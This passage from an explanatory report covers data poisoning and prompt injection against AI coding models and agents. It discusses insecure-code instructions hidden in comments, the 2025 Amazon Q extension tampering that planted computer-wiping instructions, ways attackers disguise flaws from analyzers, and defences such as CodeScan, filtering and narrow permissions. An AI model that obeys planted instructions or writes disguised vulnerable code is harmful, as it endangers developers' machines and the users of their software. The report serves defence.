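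Much of the increase came from comments that contained explicit instructions to do something insecure. GPT-4 wrote vulnerable code in 80 per cent of those cases, but in only 10 per cent when the comments just implied that security didn't matter, for example by calling the program a quick prototype. Users normally want the model to follow explicit instructions, but this is dangerous when the instructions come from a stranger's documentation and the model treats them as the user's.

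### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an attacker tampered with Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that Amazon distributes as an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. According to Amazon Web Services' *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that built the extension held a GitHub access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the code automatically went out to users in version 1.84.0.

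The code failed to run because of a syntax error, and AWS says the code changed no services or customer environments. The company replaced the token, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and told customers to stop using the affected version.

The notice does not describe what the code was for. According to 404 Media's news article *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the code included instructions for the agent to wipe users' computers. The attacker, who claimed to be exposing weak security at Amazon, did not alter the model's training. This was a conventional attack on a software supplier, except that the harmful part was partly written in plain English. Neither the build system nor the release process caught the code, and once it reached users, only the attacker's mistake is known to have stopped it.

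### Vetting and filtering the data

Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from. Improta recommends that developers build their own datasets or use trusted sources, and clean the data if they can do neither. A team that fine-tunes a model on a thousand examples can read them all, but a company that trains on much of the public web cannot. It can still keep provenance records, so that if someone discovers a poisoned project, it can find everything else from the same source.

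Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the examples before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardizing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing data, because those features could act as triggers, but they have not tested this. A company can do this and still keep a record of sources, as long as the record is separate from the text on which it trains the model.

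*Beware EviLLM* (2026) argues that poisoning is "very vulnerable to data-cleansing", and that an attacker cannot change the behaviour once the poison is in place. The second point does limit attackers, but Improta's results count against the first, at least where there is no trigger. If 250 of a company's million snippets were poisoned, Semgrep would find about 150 of them at the rates in Improta's test, and would wrongly flag roughly 76,000 safe snippets.

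Nobody could investigate that many alarms, but the company could discard every flagged snippet. It would lose less than 8 per cent of its data, though 100 poisoned examples would remain. Filtering could also remove many of the examples that teach a model the secure way to do a risky task. When Improta replaced 240 safe snippets with vulnerable versions, Semgrep's false alarms fell from 91 to 38, which suggests that it had flagged about 22 per cent of those safe snippets, compared with 4 per cent of the rest.

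### Scanning the finished model

Developers who download a model usually can't see its training data, but they can test its behaviour. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, present a tool called CodeScan that needs no access to the model's internals and no knowledge of any trigger. It works in four steps:

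1. The defender names a type of flaw and supplies ordinary unfinished programs in which it could occur.
2. CodeScan adds one possible next token to all the programs and has the model continue them, then repeats this with other tokens.
3. It looks for a code structure that keeps recurring across different programs, ignoring details such as variable names.
4. A language model checks whether the recurring structure contains the named flaw.

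In tests on 117 models with up to 34 billion parameters, CodeScan had an average F1 score of about 98 per cent. It might also flag a model that had learned to write the same insecure code by accident, but a developer would want to know about that too.

The tests covered only three types of flaw, and CodeScan can't find a type the defender hasn't named. Yan and colleagues argue that attackers tend to choose well-known flaws because those are easier to plant reliably. But an attacker who knew which flaws defenders scanned for would have a reason to choose another.

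If a scan finds poison, Improta suggests further training on clean data, or pruning, which removes the parts of the model that cause the harmful behaviour. Neither is certain to work. The attack by Tran and colleagues withstood several defences, including one based on further fine-tuning and the prefixes of the hardening method SVEN.

### Checking output and limiting permissions

Poisoning succeeds only if the vulnerable code reaches a finished program, so the detectors and exploit tests used for ordinary mistakes can also catch planted ones. Yan and colleagues describe attacks that disguise the flaw so that Semgrep, CodeQL, Bandit and even language-model detectors miss it. Exploit tests are less vulnerable to such disguises because they check what the program does rather than how its code looks. An attacker can also try out a disguise against a free analyzer in advance, but not against a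 company's private tests.

The system from Del Orbe and colleagues looks for suspicious wording in the prompt before generation. Afterwards, it analyzes the code and compares it with what the model writes without the suspect material. The prompt check alone caught 73 per cent of attacks and the code check alone caught 68 per cent. Together they caught 89 per cent, with false alarms on 0.3 per cent of harmless cases. Those rates are probably optimistic, because the attacks followed the same few templates that the researchers had studied, and the code check reused some of the analyzers that had originally labelled the answers as vulnerable.

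An agent that can run commands may do damage before anyone checks its code, so its permissions also matter. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledged that malicious text could lead its coding tools to run certain commands without asking the developer. It had already released versions that require a person to confirm those commands. In Kiro, an AI code editor, this protection applies only in supervised mode.

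Confirmation works only if the person understands what they are approving. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that commands hidden in a malicious project's settings could run automatically once a developer had agreed to trust the project. That one broad approval covered actions the developer never saw. Narrower permissions don't rely on anyone's attention. An agent without access to passwords can't leak them, whatever instructions a poisoned file contains, and a build-system token that could not change the source code would have blocked the Amazon Q attacker's route.

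Permissions limit what an agent can do to the developer's machine and accounts, but they don't stop it from omitting a certificate check in the code it was asked to write. The agent is allowed to save that file, and the flaw causes harm later, when the code runs on someone else's computer.
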